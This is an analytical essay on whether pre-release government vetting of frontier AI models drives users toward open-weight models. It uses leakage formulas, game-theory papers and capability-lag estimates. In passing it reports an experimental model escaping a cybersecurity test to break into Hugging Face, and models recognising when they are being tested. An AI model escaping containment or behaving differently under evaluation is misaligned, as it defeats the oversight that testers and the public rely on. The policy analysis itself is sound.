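# Does Pre-Release Vetting of Frontier AI Push Users Toward Open-Weight Models?

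## What pre-release vetting is and why it might send users to open-weight models

Pre-release vetting is a safety review of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by a government or government-backed body before the developer releases the model to the public. Reviewers get early access and test whether the model could, for example, help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. The review covers frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at a given date. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest frontier models in *AI #195*.

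As of December 2026, review in the United States is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it, and authorises no licensing requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Bills pending in Congress would make review mandatory, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones that would let the government block a dangerous model.

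Critics of mandatory review argue that it could undermine its own purpose by pushing users toward open-weight models, which often have weaker safeguards (the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls that developers use to prevent harmful use). A review can hold back a model that stays on its developer's servers, but it can do much less about a model that people have already downloaded. Customers who cannot get the vetted model may therefore turn to the downloadable one.

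### Closed and open-weight models

An AI model of this kind is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Control over a model depends mostly on who holds that file.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model file private and lets people use the model only through its own service or an authorised cloud company. Users type into an application or have their software send requests over the internet, and they receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and change it. People without the hardware can pay a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and sells access.

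The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chat-only services and API access, to full publication of weights, training data and code. It classes the first four levels as closed. Most of what the press calls "open source" AI is at the fifth level, where the developer publishes the weights but keeps the training code and data private.

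The developer of a closed model sees every request. It can filter requests, suspend an account, fix a flaw for all users at once or switch the model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this for copies on other people's machines. Those copies keep their refusal training, but a user can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, and can delete any filtering code that came with the model. A hosting provider can still monitor its own customers, but nobody monitors a person who runs the model at home.

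No one can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people download models, can take down their copies, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse. But someone with a stronger motive will find a copy that another user stored or posted elsewhere.

The same properties attract people with no bad intentions. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a small firm can adapt a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. People were already choosing open-weight models for these reasons, and because they tend to cost less, before anyone proposed mandatory vetting. So growth in open-weight use is not by itself evidence that restrictions are driving people away.

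### The case for vetting

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for a mandatory review that could stop a release. He reasons that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the most powerful AI models belong in the same class. He concedes that the catastrophic harms are still theoretical, but the capabilities that could cause them, above all in hacking, already exist.

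Sexton argues that a voluntary system is weak because companies can leave it whenever they like and the government's testing body is too small to do the job systematically. He puts the budget of that body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, at $15 million and wants at least $100 million. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives a lower figure of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what Britain's equivalent receives, and reports that the centre, now under a new name, has no permanent leader.

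Sexton's proposed regime would apply to any lab that releases a frontier model in the United States. It would keep testing models after release, publish as much of its reasoning as it could, and make any decision to block a model temporary and reversible where possible. Either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors could run it. Sexton acknowledges that the government route has drawbacks, because models appear every few months while agencies can take years to act, and because a White House with authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety.

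Pre-release vetting has two remaining difficulties. First, the tests may not work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a review could miss a dangerous ability. Second, customs officers can stop cars and reactors at a border, but model weights are a file that an American can download after a lab in another country publishes it. Sexton's rule would apply to a lab that releases its model in the United States, but his memo does not discuss open-weight models.

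### Four ways to restrict a model

"Restricting" a model can mean at least four different things, which people who argue about vetting often treat as one. They give users quite different reasons to leave.

When vetting delays a release, customers can still use the closed models already on sale, so they have reason to switch only if an open-weight model already does their job better. The length of the delay therefore matters a great deal. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give reviewers 30 days and possibly 30 more, MeriTalk reports. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models led the best open ones by a little less than a year. If the lead is still near that size, a 60-day review would shorten it but not eliminate it. A voluntary review also keeps customers waiting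 if the developer holds the release until it finishes, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the present American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

**Release to approved customers only.** Some users get the new model and others go without it, perhaps for a long time, even though the two groups may be competing. Sexton favours a version in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first. The problem is with borderline applicants. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) that some providers offer special access for research on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Open models are the obvious alternative for them.

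**Release with stricter safeguards.** Everyone can use the model, but it refuses more requests. Several companies did this voluntarily in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. A user who is refused can take that one task elsewhere and keep using the model for the rest, so this kind of switching is hard to see in monthly totals. It is also the kind most likely to involve sensitive work, because that is what the safeguards block.

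**Withdrawal after release** is the most abrupt of these. Companies that have built the model into their products need a replacement the same day it stops working. The leading example is the US government directive of 12 June 2026, which in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. After such an event, customers of other developers may also keep an open-weight model in reserve, since no government can switch it off remotely.

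Withdrawing a model after release is different from vetting it beforehand. Sexton cites the June directive as an argument for vetting because it followed one company's report of a way around the model's guardrails, without a systematic evaluation. If regular review made sudden withdrawals rarer, it would remove one of the stronger reasons to switch. Customers' behavior in June is therefore only indirect evidence about vetting, and it probably overstates how they would respond to a delay of a month or two.

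### The substitution argument

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro argues that restricted users will go elsewhere. Other countries will keep producing frontier models, he writes, and "open-weight models released abroad will be accessible online." American firms would bear the costs of compliance while foreign competitors faced fewer constraints. He compares this to encryption, where restrictions on mainstream American providers would do little to stop determined bad actors from getting similar tools elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes much the same point to Hall.

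Castro has other objections that don't depend on users switching to open-weight models. He thinks a licensing power would turn technical decisions into political ones, and that federal reviews are slow; safety reviews of new aircraft, he notes, take five to nine years. Slow reviews would also make switching more likely, because a review nearly that long would outlast every estimate of the closed models' lead.

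The argument needs four things to be true.

1. **A comparable open-weight model exists.** It has to be comparable for the task the user has in mind, which an overall ranking may not show. Capability tests bear on this, especially those that measure how many months open models trail closed ones.
2. **Users know of it and can run it.** Relevant evidence includes usage counts, the prices that hosting providers charge, and what it costs a business to move its software from one model to another.
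3. **They move because of the restriction.** This is displacement, as distinct from a move that price, quality or an existing trend would have produced anyway. Suppose that use of open models grows by a tenth in the month after a restriction. If it had been growing by a tenth every month before, the restriction explains none of it. Only comparisons of before and after, with the earlier trend taken into account, can settle this step.
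4. **The move raises risk.** Safety tests on open-weight models bear on this, along with information about who moved and what they would have done had they stayed.

Each step holds for some users and not others, and the size of the effect depends on how many users all four apply to. Castro asserts the first two steps. He largely assumes the third, but only for determined bad actors. He does not claim the fourth. He concludes that vetting would weaken American industry "without meaningfully reducing global access to advanced models," which is an argument that vetting is futile. A stronger argument is that vetting backfires by moving people from monitored models to unmonitored ones. Only this stronger argument needs the fourth step, so evidence that open models have poor safeguards supports only the claim that vetting backfires.

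The argument tends to leave out that a customer who loses access to one closed model can switch to another. If a rival's closed model has already passed review, switching to it may well be easier than moving to an open-weight model.

### Who switches

How much a given amount of switching matters depends heavily on who does it.

Most users are ordinary customers, such as students, programmers and firms that run help desks. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip out safeguards, and switching models does not make a help desk dangerous. But a firm that builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, and the developer cannot make that firm install a fix. American developers would also lose revenue, which is a large part of Castro's concern, but that is a commercial harm rather than a safety one.

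Defenders are the security teams and researchers who study attacks in order to stop them. Hall describes a case from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face wanted to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The developers had set these safeguards themselves, without government review, and a single case cannot show how often this happens. But it does illustrate the third step of the argument, and it is hard to explain the switch any other way. The open model let the investigation go ahead, so the harm from the restriction was limited to the time lost to refusals and any shortfall in the open model's quality.

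People who intend harm are presumably far fewer, but they are the reason for having a review. Its effect on them depends on which model they would otherwise have used. A new rule on closed models does not displace an attacker who already works with an open-weight one. An attacker who would have used the newest closed model and moves to an open one escapes the developer's monitoring but loses some capability, and vetting is partly meant to keep the greatest capability from such people for a while. The monitoring is also imperfect, since Bengio and colleagues find that attempts to get around safeguards still succeed at a high rate. Many casual misusers would not manage to modify a model, and some would give up if the usual download sites had removed it.

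One competent attacker who switches to an open-weight model may therefore affect the level of danger more than a thousand firms that move their help desks to one. Usage counts that include those firms will almost certainly not include the attacker.

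## Theory: when displaced use cancels the gain in safety

Climate policy has faced a similar objection for decades. If Europe charges its steelmakers for their carbon emissions and other countries do not, some steelmaking may move abroad, along with its emissions. Economists call this carbon leakage. Their method of measuring it applies fairly well to AI, but their estimates of its size do not.

### Carbon leakage

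*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) defines the leakage ratio as the rise in emissions outside the countries with a climate policy, divided by the fall inside them. If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and they rise by 14 tonnes elsewhere, the ratio is 14% and total emissions still fall by 86 tonnes. Above 100%, the policy increases total emissions.

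Twenty-five modelling studies provide 310 estimates of the leakage ratio. Estimates that assume no import tax to counter leakage typically range from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14% and a maximum of 41%. The ratio could in theory exceed 100% if factories outside the policy emit more per tonne of product, but no estimate came close.

A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), gives higher and more scattered figures. It reports modelled leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%, for schemes in which firms trade permits to emit. Some of this spread comes from the choice of model, as models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than narrower ones. The review also cites work on the American electricity sector that estimates leakage at 42%, with the caution that the total might pass 100%, meaning the policy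 would backfire, once coal exports and gas production are counted.

The negative rates are possible because cleaner technology can spread to countries without the policy. Something similar could happen with AI if open-weight developers later use safety methods that closed developers adopted to pass a review.

Studies of what firms actually did give different results from the models. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates of the effect on international trade in goods and found nothing statistically significant, but they did find a significant shift of investment toward places without a permit scheme. Most of the trade studies cover years when the European Union gave its vulnerable industries generous free permits, so firms had little reason to move. This suggests caution about early evidence on AI. Little switching under a voluntary review would be weak evidence about the effect of a mandatory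 one, and a few months of usage figures could miss a slower change, such as companies building their next product around an open-weight model.

The reviews also agree that wider coverage reduces leakage. In the estimates Chen and colleagues analysed, modelled leakage falls by nearly five percentage points for each additional 10% of world emissions a scheme covers. In one model they cite, leakage from lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins Europe's effort.

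### Where the comparison fails

The comparison works because both rules cover only part of a market and leave a substitute outside.

But the harm from model use depends on the user and the model, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it. Climate economists can measure leakage by counting tonnes, but anyone estimating leakage from vetting has to weight each unit of use by the harm it causes, and there is no agreed unit for that harm.

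Carbon leakage can exceed 100%, meaning that a policy raises total emissions, only if production outside the policy is dirtier and enough production moves there. Critics of vetting assume from the start that the open-weight alternative is less safe, which makes it easier to imagine vetting backfiring.

AI users can also switch faster than steel buyers. A steel buyer needs a foreign mill with spare capacity, and building a new mill takes years. A published model file can serve any number of new users if they or a hosting provider have the hardware. Branger and Quirion find higher leakage in economic models that assume buyers switch easily between domestic and foreign goods, although Chen and colleagues find no clear effect of that assumption. For these reasons, I would not treat either 14% or 27% as a forecast for AI.

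### A break-even formula

Suppose people use closed models for Q units of work a month, where a unit might be a thousand requests. Each unit causes an average harm of h_c before vetting and h_v after it. Vetting also drives away D units. A share λ (lambda) of those goes to open-weight models, where each unit causes harm h_o. Competition economists call λ a diversion ratio, meaning the share of a product's lost use that goes to a particular alternative. Then:

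- gross reduction in harm = Q·h_c − (Q − D)·h_v
- leaked harm = λ·D·h_o
- leakage rate = leaked harm ÷ gross reduction

Vetting backfires when the leakage rate is above 100%.

In an illustrative case, Q is 100 and D is 10, so a tenth of use leaves. h_c is 1 and h_v is 0.8, so vetting makes the remaining use a fifth less harmful. The gross reduction is 100 − 90 × 0.8 = 28, of which 18 comes from the safer use that stays and 10 from the use that leaves.

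If open-weight use is four times as harmful as unvetted closed use (h_o = 4), the leaked harm is 40λ. That exceeds 28 only if more than 70% of the departing units go to open-weight models (λ > 0.7). If open-weight use is only twice as harmful, the leaked harm is at most 20, so vetting cannot backfire even if every departing unit goes to an open-weight model. It could still lose up to 71% of its benefit.

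If vetting finds nothing, h_v stays at 1 and the gross reduction drops to 10. With h_o = 4, vetting then increases total harm once λ passes 0.25. An ineffective review is therefore more likely to do net harm than an effective one that drives away the same number of users.

The formula treats departing use as harmless unless it goes to open models, which is right for people who give up but wrong for people who move to another closed model. If all departing users who avoid open models move to a rival closed model with harm of 0.8 per unit, the break-even value of λ falls from 0.7 to about 0.63. The formula also covers only a single period. A firm that rebuilds its software around an open-weight model during a 60-day review may keep using it afterwards, so the leaked harm could continue after the review ends.

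### When the people who leave intend harm

Averages hide the case that worries people most, in which a few malicious users cause all the harm. Suppose 98 of the 100 units of closed use are harmless, and the other 2 come from people who intend harm and cause 50 units of harm each. Total harm is still 100, and vetting still cuts the harm from each remaining malicious unit by a fifth, to 40. If the users who leave are a cross-section of everyone, a tenth of both the malicious and the harmless use leaves, and the results are the same as before.

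If both malicious units leave, the gross reduction in harm is 100, because no harmful use remains on the closed models. If each malicious unit does four times as much harm on an open-weight model, the leaked harm is 400λ, and vetting increases total harm when more than a quarter of the malicious use moves there. The number of harmless users who leave does not affect this result.

More generally, let s be the share of malicious use that leaves, g the proportion by which vetting reduces the harm from malicious use that stays, and m the harm of malicious use on an open model relative to its harm on an unvetted closed one. Vetting backfires when:

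λ > [g + (1 − g)·s] ÷ (s·m)

Here λ refers only to the malicious users who leave. The table uses the same illustrative 20% improvement (g = 0.2) throughout.

| Share of malicious use that leaves | Relative harm on an open model | Leakage rate if half of it goes to open models | Vetting backfires if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 times | 71% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 2 times | 36% | cannot backfire |
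| 50% | 4 times | 167% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 4 times | 200% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 2 times | 100% | 0.50 |
| 100% | half | 25% | cannot backfire |

The last row is a real possibility, because an attacker who moves to an open-weight model gives up some capability. If a closed model blocks three in four malicious requests and an open one blocks none, the difference in safeguards alone would make the open model four times as harmful. If the open model's answers are half as useful to an attacker, the ratio falls to two, and if they are an eighth as useful, it falls to a half. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that analysts should judge openness by its "marginal" risk, the change in risk relative to what closed models and other technologies already make possible. The ratio m is one version of that comparison.

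Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes expertise, which also limits λ. This should keep some malicious users from switching, although those who manage it are probably the more dangerous ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that well-resourced actors account for most of the risk from open-weight models at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may study open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe directly because their developers monitor use.

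The share of malicious use that leaves, s, is probably the hardest of these quantities to measure, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

### Formal models of AI regulation

The formula takes people's behaviour as given, whereas game theory can derive it from what each player stands to gain. Existing models of AI regulation do this for developers but explain little about how users behave.

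*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) studies rules that exempt open models from legal duties. One company, the generalist, has built a general-purpose model and decides how open to make it, from 0 (no release) to 1 (fully open). A second company, the specialist, adapts it to a particular field, and the two bargain over the revenue. The regulator sets an openness threshold, and the generalist pays a penalty if its model falls below it. Greater openness lowers the specialist's costs but reduces the generalist's revenue from selling access.

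The penalty resembles the burden of a review that applies only to closed models, since a developer could avoid either one by publishing its weights. The model its customers already use would then become open-weight, and all of its use would carry the harm of open-weight use, not just the D units that would have moved to another model. Critics usually describe a different route to displacement, in which customers switch models.

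How likely that is depends on how good the model is. In the game, the generalist is indifferent between staying closed and meeting the threshold when:

p = θ·(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)·α₁

In this condition, p is the penalty and θ is the openness threshold. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ after it. The generalist's share of closed revenue is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and c is the cost of running the model relative to revenue. At any lower penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed. With illustrative values of 0.5 for θ and δ, 0.15 for ε and 0.01 for c, the penalty needed for the generalist to open the model is about 0.7 at performance 1 and about 3.4 at performance 5. The penalty rises because the generalist earns more from a better model while it is closed.

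Qiu and colleagues find three outcomes. When the penalty is too small relative to the threshold, the generalist pays it and stays closed, so both companies lose and the model becomes no more open. (If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the generalist does not release the model at all.) When the base model is weak, the right penalty can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves an opened model enough to make up for the lost revenue. When the base model is strong, a large enough penalty still makes the generalist open it, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense.

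Applied to vetting, this suggests that developers of the best closed models would rather accept a review than publish their weights. Developers of weaker models would have more reason to publish, but a rule limited to frontier models might not cover them. The game has no end users or rival developers, so it cannot represent users switching between models. It also treats openness as generally good, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a real regulator would also have to consider safety risks.

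*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) does include safety. Its game also has a generalist and a specialist, who each invest in making a product safer and share revenue that rises with the product's safety. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or for both.

In the paper's simplest example, a minimum safety requirement makes the product less safe. With equal costs and an even split of revenue, each company contributes 0.25 without regulation, for a total safety level of 0.5. The regulator then requires the specialist alone to ensure that the product reaches 0.38, which is below its current level. The generalist now knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it can cut its own contribution to zero and save the cost. The specialist brings the product to 0.38 and stops. By the paper's formulas, safety falls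 by about a quarter. The same thing happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, while a lower one changes nothing.

Setting minimum safety levels for both companies can avoid this. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles, and each company's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Each company already wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the rule makes that promise credible.

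Despite its title, the paper gives little support to the claim that vetting backfires through switching. In its model, regulation backfires because the generalist invests first and leaves the rest of the work to a specialist who must comply. The model has no unregulated competitor, and users do not choose between products. Pre-release vetting also falls on the generalist, and in the paper's example with three specialists, regulating the generalist alone made all three products slightly safer. The backfiring result is more relevant to a rule that would bind only the companies that host or adapt open-weight models, because the original developers might then do less safety work.

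*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), by Xu, Wang and colleagues, does include consumers in its model. In one numerical example, a rule requiring full openness raises total welfare from about 60 to about 194. Welfare here is company profits plus the benefit to consumers, and it doesn't subtract harm from misuse. The example may be a reason to value open models, but it can't show whether moving people to them makes anyone less safe.

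### The evidence in *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to AI can move risk to places where nobody can see it. He expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware if governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, and he cites several facts as empirical support.

The strongest evidence concerns chips. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Export controls clearly caused this smuggling, in the sense that nobody needs to smuggle a legal product. But the figure doesn't measure how many chips the controls kept from reaching their buyers, so it cannot give a leakage rate. Gomes also argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical goods and poorly on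 software that anyone can copy. Evidence about chips may therefore not apply to model weights.

Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That figure counts uploads, including many small variants of the same model, and does not measure use. Nor does he compare the growth before and after any restriction. Falling costs could also explain the growth. By his own figures, the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in about two years, which would have encouraged people to run and adapt models with or without restrictions.

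The third indicator is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that some employees break workplace bans, but not how many comply. Those who broke the bans were also using the prohibited tools, not switching to open-weight models. The paper's conclusion also cites the substitution of foreign AI services as an empirical indicator, but the body contains no measurement of it.

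None of this shows that restrictions increase risk overall. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially when a model has extreme capabilities. He claims only that displacement may offset the gain in safety, which is a weaker claim than his title suggests.

Gomes's argument also concerns restricting open-weight models, which is nearly the reverse of vetting closed ones. People who still want open models may have to hide their use if a government restricts them. If it vets only closed models, the open ones remain legal, and customers can switch to them through an ordinary hosting provider that keeps records and sends invoices. Switching would then be easier than in the cases Gomes describes, but much of it would be more visible. His argument about hidden use applies mainly to people who run a model on their own machines.

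His point about alternatives applies better here. Gomes expects more people to stay under oversight if a restriction comes with subsidised, monitored cloud access, although he accepts that those trying to evade oversight would still leave. In the formula, such an offer would reduce D, the amount of use that leaves. It would have much less effect on s, the share of malicious use that leaves, because many of those users want to avoid monitoring.

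## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Whether customers can switch to a comparable open-weight model depends largely on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure it.

### Two ways to state the gap

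Analysts can measure the gap between the best open and closed models as the difference in their scores on one date, or as how much earlier a closed model first reached the open model's score. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gave both figures using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, nine points below the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months earlier.

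The score gap measures how much quality customers would give up by switching to an open model today. The lag is a length of time, so it is the better figure to compare with the length of a review. The two can also move separately. When a closed developer releases a much better model, the score gap widens that day but the lag stays the same, because the date a closed model first reached the open model's score has not changed.

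The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when the Chinese company Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. An open model's lag is therefore smallest when measured on its release day.

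### How Epoch AI calculates the lag

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, averages the lag over a whole period. It uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI published an estimate covering 1 January to 28 May. For each day in that period, they:

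1. find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score available by that date;
2. look back for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open one;
3. count the days between the two dates.

The average of these daily counts is four months. This figure depends heavily on the "not significantly better" criterion in step 2. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson repeatedly resample the benchmark results at random and recalculate the scores. They count the open model as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the samples. If they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months. The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

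Epoch AI estimated earlier, in October 2025, that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, with a score gap of about 7 points. The difference between the two estimates is only weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind, because the newer one covers five months and one early or late release could account for much of the change.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading closed developers also do not always release their most capable models.

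### Why the estimates differ

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026, and estimates of its lag behind closed models range from two to eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released two months earlier, according to CAISI, the American testing centre. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. CAISI's own tests put it at about eight months.

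CAISI scores models much as an examiner might score students who sat different papers. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimates capability and difficulty from results for 35 models across 16 benchmarks, then converts them to a scale on which V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times V4 Pro's.

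The gap was much wider on some tests than on others. V4 Pro solved 96% of a public set of competition mathematics problems, against 99% for GPT-5.5. On two private tests, it scored 44% against 78% at rewriting software in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on abstract reasoning puzzles. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make V4 Pro look bad.

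DeepSeek would get results like these if it had tuned its model to public benchmarks. But the private tests are also harder, which could also explain the results, because an easy test cannot separate two models that both score near 100%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that models from every period should not be measured on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

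The lag also depends on the task. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that usually need ten years of security experience. V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it, and GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it.

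AISI also ran both models through a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even at release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan.

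AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general lag at four to eight months in December 2025, based on other organisations' data. The International AI Safety Report's February 2026 estimate of less than a year is consistent with all of these figures but too broad to be much use in assessing a 30-day or 60-day review.

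American tests of GLM-5.2 gave results similar to the British ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model about four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

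CAISI measured the closed models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards switched off. Its estimates therefore compare what the models can do, which may differ from what the public can get them to do.

The measured lag also depends on the start and end dates. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected cyber defenders only. An analyst who measures from that date will get a longer lag than one who, like Raschka, counts only closed models that the public can use. The end date can vary too, because developers sometimes offer an open model through their own service before they publish its weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety tests.

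### Estimates for the newest models

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but was well behind the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also asked the models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, whereas the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The institutes did not convert these results into months. Raschka estimates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general capability at release.

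Two estimates for GLM-5.3, released after Kimi K3, also concern hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, Barry estimates that it scores where the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) estimate that models similar to Mythos Preview arrived about five months after its announcement. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their comparison is looser than Barry's because it rests on GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview both being able to build complete attacks without human help.

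On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag is therefore about twice as long for customers who cannot or will not use a Chinese model.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave the longest recent estimate, suggesting in November that the gap could grow to nine months. It cites tighter American controls on chips and stronger defences against copying, but gives no method for the figure. It also presents Epoch AI's result on hacking as a measure of general capability.

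In June, Dborin (2026, *Prediction*) extended the trend in one Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. He doubted the result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for the same date. It comes from a different Artificial Analysis index, so it is not an exact test of the forecast, but it gives no sign that the gap has closed.

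### What a review does to the lag

If a review delays a closed model's release and open developers keep to their own schedule, the period before any open model matches the closed one shrinks by the length of the delay. With a lag of 120 days without a review, close to Epoch AI's average, a 30-day delay leaves 90 days and a 60-day delay leaves 60.

Open developers may not keep to their own schedule if they learn from closed releases. Suppose their matching model slips by a fraction β (beta) of the delay. The exclusive period is then:

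L − (1 − β)·d

With L = 120, d = 60 and β = 0.5, the exclusive period is 90 days. If β is 1, open developers are also delayed by the full amount, so the lag does not change.

The table applies the formula to some of the measured lags.

| Lag without a review | 30-day delay, β = 0 (or 60-day delay, β = 0.5) | 60-day delay, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, Raschka) | 34 days | 4 days |
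| 95 days (Kimi K3 at release, Raschka) | 65 days | 35 days |
| 120 days (average for early 2026, Epoch AI) | 90 days | 60 days |
| 240 days (DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI) | 210 days | 180 days |

The table probably overstates the effect of a review for two reasons. A review can run alongside the developer's own safety tests, and a 30-day review would then delay the release by less than 30 days. The voluntary American review may also have already delayed some closed models released since June 2026. The measured lag would then already reflect part of the delay, and subtracting d would count that part twice.

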